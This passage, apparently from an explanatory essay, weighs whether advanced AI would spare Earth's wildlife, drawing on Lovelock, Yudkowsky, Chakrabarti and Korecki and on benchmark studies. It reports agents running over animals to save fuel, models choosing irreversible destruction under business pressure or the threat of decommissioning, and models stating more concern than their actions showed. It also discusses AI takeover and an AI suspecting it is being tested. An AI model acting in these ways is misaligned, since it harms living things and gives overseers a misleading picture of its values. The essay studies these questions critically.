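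Lovelock says only that the machines will need the living world "initially at least". He hopes that it can enjoy a peaceful retirement, and expects the new age to mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life. Appleyard reports that he expects this age to last only about a century. At the rate Lovelock describes, the Sun brightens by less than one part in 100 million over a century, so its slow warming would give the machines little reason to keep living things for that long. Their reason would be the cooling that living things already provide, and they would have that reason only until they had a substitute.

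In his Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas mentions wheat and cows in his argument from dependence. But these are farm species, and farmers often clear wilder land to make room for them. He also points out that ocean bacteria called *Prochlorococcus* make a good deal of the oxygen people breathe. Machines don't breathe, so an AI would need those bacteria only if it needed or cared about something that breathes.

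### Living things as insurance and information

An AI that could manage without living things might still keep them in case they proved useful. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in an open letter to future AI systems, which he hopes will end up in their training data. The letter, which updates one that James Miller and three co-authors wrote in 2023, mostly assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people and could use their atoms for something else.

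Chakrabarti argues that a young AI will learn much more over time, so it should avoid closing off options. It might be able to restore an ecosystem it had destroyed, but that could take more resources than leaving it alone. He also thinks living things are worth studying. Humanity is a real example of an advanced species that evolved, and knowledge of it could help an AI that later met other such species.

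Suppose clearing a forest would gain an AI 10 units, but there is a 5% chance that the AI will later discover a use for the forest worth 1,000 units. If nothing could substitute for the forest in that use, clearing it would gain 10 units but lose an expected 50, so the AI should keep it. The table shows how substitutes change the result.

| What the AI could do if it later wanted the forest | Expected loss from clearing | Gain from clearing | Better choice |
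|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 | Keep the forest |
| Restore it at a cost of 100 | 5 | 10 | Clear it |
| Use samples and records that provide 90% of its value | 5 | 10 | Clear it |

With these numbers, keeping the forest is better only if restoring it would cost more than 200 and the samples would miss more than a fifth of its value.

Samples might miss a lot, because an archive holds only what somebody thought to collect. A frozen seed contains a tree's genes but not the soil organisms the tree relies on, and the Prussian foresters learned how much those organisms mattered only after they had planted spruce twice. The gastric-brooding frog, which raised its young in its stomach, is extinct, so nobody can now observe how its stomach did this.

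An AI that understood these gaps might keep large areas of the living world for a while. But the gaps would shrink as it learned more, so this reason for restraint would weaken as the AI became more capable. It might eventually decide that a few small reserves were enough. Lovelock imagines that machines might similarly exhibit people in living collections, as Kew Gardens exhibits plants to Londoners.

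Curiosity can also endanger the thing being studied. An AI that wanted to understand how lakes collapse might learn more by poisoning a hundred of them than by leaving them alone.

Chakrabarti suggests a second kind of insurance. The AI might be inside a simulation that its makers are using to test it, or aliens might be watching how it treats weaker forms of life. If so, destroying the biosphere could lead them to distrust it. An AI can't rule these possibilities out, and even a small chance of a severe penalty could justify using a few resources to preserve nature. But some observers might want the AI to leave every species alone, while others might judge it by how quickly it stopped animals from eating one another alive. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the AI would not know how aliens would interpret its actions.

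### Whether lasting systems must respect limits

In the same Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas argues that an intelligence that destroyed everything around it to pursue one goal could not last. He says nothing in biology works like the machine that people who fear AI often imagine, one that makes as many paperclips as possible. An animal has to eat, but one that never stopped eating would die, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of rest.

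He compares survival to an ant walking on a tent. The edge of the tent, where it touches the ground, represents starving, freezing, drying out and all the other ways to die. The ant has to stay away from the edge, but it doesn't have to climb to any particular point.

Human choices also fail to fit a single scale of value. If people always picked the option that scored higher on one scale, they would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that they sometimes do. In one of his illustrations, a man plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then better brakes, because each seems worth the small extra price. When the total reaches $2,593, he decides he would rather have the basic car.

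Agüera y Arcas concludes that intelligence is "an ecology" in which many different minds model one another. Destroying variety would therefore make an AI less intelligent. He adds that nothing can grow forever, because anything that keeps doubling soon runs out of room.

But growth could destroy ecosystems before it stops. Suppose an AI's factories cover 0.1% of the world's land and double in area every year. They cover about half of it after nine years and all of it after ten. Growth then stops, as Agüera y Arcas says it must, but there is no land left for anything else. Even if the factories later fell into ruin, the species that had lived there would not come back. Life as a whole recovered from the die-offs he acknowledges in Earth's past, but many species were lost permanently.

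Having many goals wouldn't lead an AI to protect forests unless protecting them was one of those goals. It could balance speed, safety, profit and its users' approval while giving no weight to forests. People, for example, have many competing desires and have still caused a climate crisis that Agüera y Arcas thinks could drive many species extinct.

In his tent metaphor, evolution puts few limits on what a creature does as long as it stays alive, and a smarter creature has a bigger tent and so more freedom. A very intelligent AI would then have more ways to survive, and some of them might involve no wild animals. It could also get its variety from thousands of different AI designs, which would give it other minds to model even without animals.

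### How cheap it would be to spare Earth

Advanced AI might leave Earth alone because it could find almost everything it wanted elsewhere. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 km, and by the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million km. Earth's share of it is

(6,400 / (2 × 150,000,000))²,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost nothing.

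Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet Arnault will not send $77 to anyone who asks. He might pay $77 for something he wanted, but then he would be paying because he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would have little to do with it. Even if he gave away $77 at a time, at random, until he had nothing left, he could make only about 2.2 billion payments, far fewer than the number of things he could spend the money on.

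Yudkowsky and his opponents disagree less than it seems. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to everything it could do with the Sun's whole output, and the value of each part is proportional to the energy it uses. The AI would lose about 0.45 billionths of that value by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. It would therefore spare Earth if it valued a living Earth at one billionth, but not if it valued it at a tenth of a billionth or at nothing. Yudkowsky is right that the AI must have some concern for Earth, though his opponents are right that very little would be enough because the sacrifice is so small.

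Preserving Earth's ecosystems might require an AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun as raw material, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and mass and energy ultimately limit how much computing a machine can do. An AI that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to leave it burning for Earth's sake or light Earth some other way.

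Timing matters more. An AI with no equipment in space has only Earth to work with, so leaving half the land to wildlife would mean giving up half the land it could use. A one-billionth concern for wildlife would be far too weak to justify that. The AI might need only a small industrial base to reach space, and then it could leave plenty of land to wildlife early on. But if it expanded across Earth first, it might have cleared the forests long before it had enough resources in space to spare them with little loss.

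Saving people would also take fewer resources than saving nature. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI with a slight fondness for people could house and feed them on a small part of the planet and use the rest for something else. It couldn't preserve wild forests and oceans this way, because they need the sunlight that falls on them.

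An AI might be content with a modest amount of energy, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would be the last one anyone built. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and training a system to solve hard problems tends to make it persistent. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. His point about companies is convincing while they are competing, but it would not apply if governments or the companies agreed to stop building more.

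### Whether training could supply the concern

Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept that an AI would need a reason to spare Earth, but think training might supply one. Natural selection made people kind, at least to members of their own group, because they had to live together. Developers train AI on human writing, a great deal of which expresses love for wild places, and then reward it for answers that people approve of. This might produce a similar kindness.

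Claude cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which is weak evidence that training can produce restraint even when strategy doesn't require it, though nothing real was at stake. However, models also learn from human writing that gives instructions for logging.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to develop strange and complicated desires of its own. Training might also make an AI care about something close to nature instead of nature itself. People evolved a taste for ripe fruit, and many now satisfy it with sweets that contain no fruit. An AI with a similar taste for forests might satisfy it with descriptions of forests.

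The fact that an AI would need only a little concern to preserve nature is reassuring only if that concern is for the right thing. If one billionth of an AI's attention is enough to save Earth's wildlife, it is also enough to remake it, for instance by straightening every river because the AI cares slightly about tidiness.

### What human conservation suggests

The *Cosmic Stewardship Argument*, a one-page outline, starts from the premise that advanced intelligences are likely to have ethical frameworks that prioritise preservation. This premise assumes most of the conclusion. Humans do offer a real example, since they are the most intelligent species on Earth and some of them work hard to prevent other species from dying out. A more intelligent AI might do the same, and its greater abilities would make the work easier.

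Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their If Anyone Builds It page that an AI probably wouldn't share people's wish to preserve nature, and that people would be in trouble even if it did. Conservation often loses when it conflicts with something else people want. They allow that better technology might remove many of those conflicts, but they are more concerned that people want to protect the parts of nature they like. For example, many people would be glad to lose the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children a year.

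A powerful conservationist might also change what it preserved. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might see humans the way humans see painful parasites, and produce a new breed without loneliness, or without music. That gives people a reason to fear an AI with humanlike conservation instincts, but the prospect is more mixed for other species, since some of the changes might benefit them.

The human record only partly supports the analogy, because human affection does little for a wild animal if people also use the land it lives on. Agüera y Arcas puts the number of domestic cats at about 220 million and the number of snow leopards at about 3,000. Few people wish snow leopards harm, but snow leopards need large stretches of mountain and wild prey, while cats can live in people's homes.

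People have sometimes stopped doing damage once they understood it. Lovelock invented a detector that could find tiny traces of chemicals in the air. It almost certainly supplied evidence for *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book blaming the insecticide DDT for destroying wildlife. He later used it to find chlorofluorocarbons, gases from refrigerators, over Ireland and on a voyage towards the Antarctic. These gases damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Refrigerator makers had argued that the gases didn't spread through the atmosphere, but governments agreed to phase them out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

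The protocol protected wildlife, but it also protected people from the same ultraviolet light, so it is better evidence that people will act when they are in danger than that they will act for other species. An AI that ultraviolet light couldn't hurt would lack that motive. Climate change threatens people too, yet Agüera y Arcas complains that decades of effort have not produced an effective global agreement on carbon dioxide emissions. Knowing about the damage was not enough when reducing it meant giving up something valuable.

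Nature may also recover because people no longer need the land. Agüera y Arcas expects the human population to peak this century and then decline, which could let damaged ecosystems grow back. He reports that unclaimed land in Japan could cover an area larger than Ireland by 2040. This would help many species without anyone having to care about them. But it gives little reason to expect AI to free up land too, because he expects the number of AIs to grow much faster than the human population ever did. If each AI needs electricity and hardware, the pressure on land could rise even as the number of people falls.

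### Three kinds of care for wild animals

If training succeeded and an AI cared deeply about the living world, it would still have to decide what to do about the screwworm, a fly whose larvae hatch in living animals and eat their flesh.

Chakrabarti tells the AI that a universal morality, if there is one, might value both preserving biological life and preventing unnecessary suffering. These values conflict in the case of the screwworm, a fly whose hosts will go on suffering unless it is wiped out or changed. A third view is that nature should be left alone, whatever happens in it.

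| Situation | Protect species | Reduce suffering | Leave nature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screwworms are common | Keep the flies | Remove or alter them | Do nothing |
| Snow leopards are dying out from a natural disease | Treat them and breed more | Treat them, but perhaps don't breed more, because they kill other animals | Do nothing |
| An imported beetle is killing a forest | Kill the beetles | Do whatever causes the least pain | Do nothing, or remove the beetles because people brought them |

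Part of the conflict is about whether species or individuals matter. The philosopher Peter Singer counts the suffering of animals as well as people. On this view, a rare animal's pain matters no more than a common animal's. A conservationist might spend enough on saving one snow leopard to save a thousand stray cats, because the leopard is one of only 3,000. Agüera y Arcas thinks it is a mistake to look for a single scale on which to compare them. But an AI with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

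Animals that have many young usually lose most of them early. If a pair of frogs produces 1,000 tadpoles and the population stays the same size, on average two survive to replace their parents and 998 die young. If tadpoles can suffer, and most of their short lives are more painful than pleasant, a healthy pond may contain more suffering than an empty one. Someone who cared only about suffering might then prefer fewer frogs, even though a conservationist would consider the pond to be thriving.

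That conclusion depends on whether a tadpole feels anything and whether a brief life can be worth living, and an AI might be unsure about both. It might also be wrong about the effects of intervening. If it removed the screwworms, more deer might survive the summer and then starve in the winter because there was too little food. These uncertainties are a good reason to begin with small, reversible changes, but they become a weaker reason for inaction as the AI gets better at predicting the results.

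Yudkowsky and Soares mention the compromise of altering parasites so that they numb their hosts or lay their eggs in plants. A fly that anaesthetised its host would still exist, and the host would feel less pain. Anyone who wanted nature left alone would object, and so might a conservationist who thought the altered fly had replaced the original species. Treating predators the same way would require much greater changes. Leopards that ate plants would need different teeth and stomachs, and without leopards hunting them, wild sheep might need contraception to limit their numbers.

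Leaving nature alone seems to avoid these decisions, and it is often people's only practical option because they can't treat every infested deer. An AI that could treat them all would have to decide whether to do so or let the larvae keep eating.

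## What present AI systems do for and to ecosystems

People already ask language models about nature, let LLM agents make decisions that affect animals, and use other AI systems to plan nature reserves, though no AI system yet has the power to decide what happens to the screwworm. The data centres that run these systems use electricity, water and land.

### What models say about nature

Most language models give greener survey answers than the average German. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from Germany's national environmental survey. Seven of the questions concern feelings, such as outrage at deforestation, and the other ten concern beliefs, such as whether people should use no more raw materials than can grow back. Nineteen models scored above the 2024 German average on both sets of questions, and only four scored below it on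 both. The gaps were mostly modest.

The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. When users introduced themselves as, for example, the finance chief of a large company or an employee of an environmental charity, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position on the two ten-point scales moved by an average of 1.9 points, and GPT-5.2's moved by 0.7.

Models' answers about the value of ecosystems were even less stable. The amount a model would spend on preserving them could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions, so these answers don't show that models place a consistent value on ecosystems. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that models handle large numbers badly.

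Models' answers about animals also depend on the type of question. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that most models showed slightly less prejudice against other species than people do on a standard questionnaire. But when they had to choose between saving one human and saving many animals, they favoured the human more strongly than people did. In a third test, where the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with specified mental abilities, people chose the human whatever the abilities were, while models often chose whichever had the greater abilities.

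### What agents do when sparing an animal has a price

A model that says it cares about animals might still run one over to save fuel. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested this by having nine models direct simulated tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock wasted 10 units and dented the tractor. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so when models ran over animals, it wasn't because they misunderstood the controls.

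One version of the instructions said the crew's score would depend on its deliveries, teamwork and morality, but didn't define morality. The other version didn't mention morality. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its path. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 5, which had no comparable result for the second version.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
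| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Sparing the animals reduced the harvest very little. When the instructions mentioned morality, GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 30 shifts and still delivered more corn than any other model. It killed every animal it met when the instructions didn't mention morality.

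The effect of the moral instruction is also easy to weaken. Adding four short points about how the tractor works, none of which mentions animals, raised the share of animals driven over from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel, 17% at 1 unit and 39% at 8 units.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, although the instructions didn't say which animals belonged to the farm. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they treated them as property. They note that *Speciesism in AI* found the reverse in written answers, in which models were more willing to justify harm to farmed animals than to other animals. The two studies used slightly different categories, but the contrast is a good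 reason not to infer how models will act from what they write.

Agents also overlook harm that nobody points out to them. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings from lists that included bullfights, elephant rides and marine parks. An agent choosing at random would avoid options that exploit animals 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and 40% of the time.

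The researchers wrote the harmful option to be the best match for each request, so these low rates don't show that the models prefer cruelty. A human travel agent might have booked the bullfight too, but nobody has tested that yet. When the researchers told the AI agent that it worked for a travel company that cared about animals, the share of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

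Publicity seems to affect agents' choices more than the type of harm does. Agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They were more likely to avoid an activity if animal welfare made up a large share of what people write and search for about it. An AI that learned its concern for animals this way might protect famous species and neglect obscure ones such as the giant earwig, as people do.

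Of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking travel and worst at sparing animals in its path. Even a model's actions in one kind of task, then, don't reliably predict its actions in another.

### Irreversible damage under pressure

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested AI models on scenarios in which one option irreversibly harms a living system, or something else of value, for a short-term gain. The instructions put the model under six levels of pressure. The mildest is neutral, and later ones make one business target the only measure of success, threaten to decommission the model, or tell it to ignore side effects. A model's score is roughly the share of scenarios in which it chose the destructive option, averaged over the six levels.

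Scores for 21 models ranged from 0 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0, the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232, and most of the rest yielded more often. Eleven models also gave usable ratings of how much they cared about the things at stake, and six of them stated much more concern than their choices showed.

The zeros should be read with caution because Claude models helped write the scenarios, which might favour other Claude models, and each model took the test only once. Northen and Wang add that a score of 0 could mean either that a model has a deep concern for living things or that its concern is shallow but the test wasn't hard enough to overcome it.

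They also tried to train such a concern into Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. Before training, the model chose the destructive option in none of the 22 irreversible scenarios at the mildest level and in 17 at the harshest. The training used a small collection of documents about outcomes that are good for people, nature and AI together, including adapted World Bank project reviews. After the lightest version of this training, the model chose the destructive option in only one of the 22 scenarios at the harshest level. It still went ahead when that was right, for example against crop pests.

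Heavier training worked less well, and the most heavily trained version gave way in seven of the 22. That ordering may not be reliable, because changing only the software version used to run the original model moved its score by more than half the gap between the best and worst trained versions. The gap between trained and untrained models is much larger, and it remained when the models were told to use green language but base their decisions on business figures. With that instruction, the original model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.97 and the lightly trained model's rose from 0.004 to 0.07.

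Reasoning had opposite effects in the two studies. In HarvestBench, turning off Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning raised its kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral instruction in place. In Northen and Wang's test, letting the original Qwen model write out its reasoning raised its score from 0.25 to 0.41, although about half of those answers ran out of space and the researchers had to force a choice. A simple explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow whatever its instructions emphasise, which was morality in HarvestBench and a business target in Northen and Wang's test. This is consistent with the idea that intelligence doesn't supply the concern by itself.

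### Planning nature reserves

The models in these tests had other tasks that conflicted with protecting nature, but in conservation planning, people give the system the task of protecting species. Lapeyrolerie and Chapman (2021) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* that reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) suits this work because it can handle changing, uncertain environments and can train on simulations that ecologists already have.

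The best-known planner of this kind is CAPTAIN, which Daniele Silvestro and three colleagues described in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (2022). It learns in a simulated landscape divided into cells, where species reproduce and spread while human activity and a changing climate threaten them. The program uses each cell's survey results, level of disturbance and cost of protection to choose which cells to protect on a limited budget. After many simulated runs, it favours the choices that earned the most reward, for instance by preventing the most extinctions.

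Older software such as Marxan searches for the cheapest set of sites that meets a fixed target for every species, such as a tenth of its range. It normally works from a single map, whereas CAPTAIN can change its plan as new surveys arrive. Silvestro and colleagues found that CAPTAIN did better than Marxan in simulations and with real data on Madagascar's native trees, where it met its targets more reliably. Regular surveys improved the results considerably, even when they contained the sort of mistakes volunteers make.

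All of these comparisons took place on a computer. A field test would protect some areas on CAPTAIN's advice and others on Marxan's, then count the surviving species years later. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain when poachers ignore a boundary or a government runs out of money.

### How the reward decides which species survive

A planner saves what its reward counts. Suppose it can afford to protect only one of three sites.

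| Site | Area | Species that would otherwise die out | Yearly value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | 500 km² | 1 | $1 million |
| Valley | 40 km² | 12 | $2 million |
| Mangrove swamp | 100 km² | 3 | $30 million |

Of three equally skilled planners, the one rewarded for area protects the moor, the one rewarded for preventing extinctions protects the valley, and the one rewarded for value to people protects the swamp, which shelters a town from storms. The choice of reward also mattered in CAPTAIN's simulations, where aiming for the largest protected area led to the loss of more species.

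Counting species isn't neutral either. By that measure, 12 similar beetle species in the valley are worth 12 times as much as the moor's one species, even if that species is the last survivor of an ancient family. Keeping a common bird common adds nothing to the count.

People also have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose one plan is certain to save 70 of 100 species, while another has an 80% chance of saving 90 and a 20% chance of saving only 10. The second saves 74 on average, so a planner that maximises the average will choose it, despite the one in five chance of losing 90 species. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) approaches conservation planning with a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the whole range of possible results. A planner with this information can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but people still have to decide how much.

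A poorly chosen reward could do a lot of damage when a program sets fishing quotas, one of Lapeyrolerie and Chapman's examples. A program rewarded only for profit could learn to empty a lake of slow-growing fish, as Clark's owner would, even if it were called a conservation tool.

### What AI takes from ecosystems

AI also affects nature through the data centres it runs in. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and about 485 TWh in 2025. In 2025 the agency projected about 945 TWh for 2030. Consumption would have to grow by about 14% a year from the 2025 level to reach that, slightly less than the 17% growth in 2025.

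Much of this electricity is not used for AI, because data centres also store email, stream films and process payments. Companies rarely publish AI's share. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in 2025 that AI might account for about a fifth of the total, and that this could approach half by the end of that year.

Data centres use water for cooling, and so do many of the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity used roughly 800 billion more. The effect on wildlife depends heavily on where the water is taken from. A withdrawal that may hardly change a river in a wet region could, if taken from a desert spring, wipe out a fish species that lives nowhere else.

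Data centres occupy little land, but their power supply can need much more. If solar farms yielding 80 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre supplied all 485 TWh of the centres' annual electricity use, they would cover about 6,000 km², almost four times the area of Greater London but only about 0.004% of the world's land. The damage would depend on whether the panels were built over car parks or wild grassland, and on how long demand kept growing.

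Few people have tried to convert such figures into harm to species. *BIRDS* (2026) does this for the electricity and hardware that language models need to answer requests, by combining regional environmental data with standard estimates of how much each kind of pollution or resource use harms living things. Its results are useful for comparing ways of running a model, but they are too uncertain to measure actual damage. They also leave out training and whatever people do with the answers. Helping a logging company find more forest to cut, for example, could do far more harm than generating the electricity used to answer its request.

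People decide where to build data centres and how to power them, so these figures show nothing about what an AI would want.

### Korecki's Biospheric AI

An AI may protect only what its designers tell it to value, and Korecki (2024) argues in *Biospheric AI* that their usual choices are too narrow. Most research on AI values aims to satisfy human preferences, but these conflict with one another, and an AI that followed them could damage nature whenever people wanted something else. Some philosophers would extend moral concern to all beings that can feel. That would include a boar but leave out the oak it shelters under, and the fungi and flows of water and nutrients that keep both alive.

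Korecki proposes instead that AI should not harm the biosphere, which he defines as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent. His main argument is that AI should not harm humans, and that harming the biosphere harms humans because people depend on it as an organ depends on a body.

The second premise is true of large-scale destruction but doubtful for small losses. If a beetle that lives on one remote mountain dies out, it may be impossible to find anyone worse off. The argument would also weaken if technology gave people other sources of food and oxygen. Korecki recognises that the argument rests on human interests, and offers another based on the idea that the biosphere has rights of its own. He recognises that an AI might then harm people to protect nature, and replies that people are part of the biosphere. But he also says that the death of some organisms is a normal part of the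 biosphere's cycles, so this reply gives any particular person little protection.

His suggested designs include an AI that continually monitors living systems through sensors and other links. A more ambitious design gives the AI a body that works only while certain natural cycles continue, and that decomposes at the end of its life. Such an AI would have a reason to protect those cycles. As with the termite, though, that reason would extend only to the living things it needed, and an AI that could redesign its body might remove the dependence.

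Korecki also imagines language models representing animals and ecosystems in legal disputes. Human representatives do this imperfectly because they have interests of their own. A language model might have fewer, but the tests described above suggest that whoever wrote its instructions could change what it said on a river's behalf. For example, a dam company and a fishing club could each produce a model that argued for their side while appearing to represent the river sincerely.

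Korecki wants AI to study nature before it tries to manage it. Researchers already use machine learning to look for patterns in the calls of sperm whales, and he hopes people will one day be able to ask animals what they prefer. That might reveal what a whale wants, but it wouldn't settle what is best for an ocean, because the whale's interests presumably conflict with those of the squid it eats.

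Korecki tries to avoid this problem by forbidding harm instead of requiring an AI to make nature flourish, because he thinks harm is easier to recognise. He describes harm as a significant loss of the biosphere's future possibilities or, more simply, as a reduction in the number of living beings it can support. Fertiliser washing off farmland can turn a clear lake green with algae and kill its trout, yet the lake may then contain many more living things. Most people who knew the lake would say it had been harmed, but an AI that followed the simpler definition literally might add more fertiliser.
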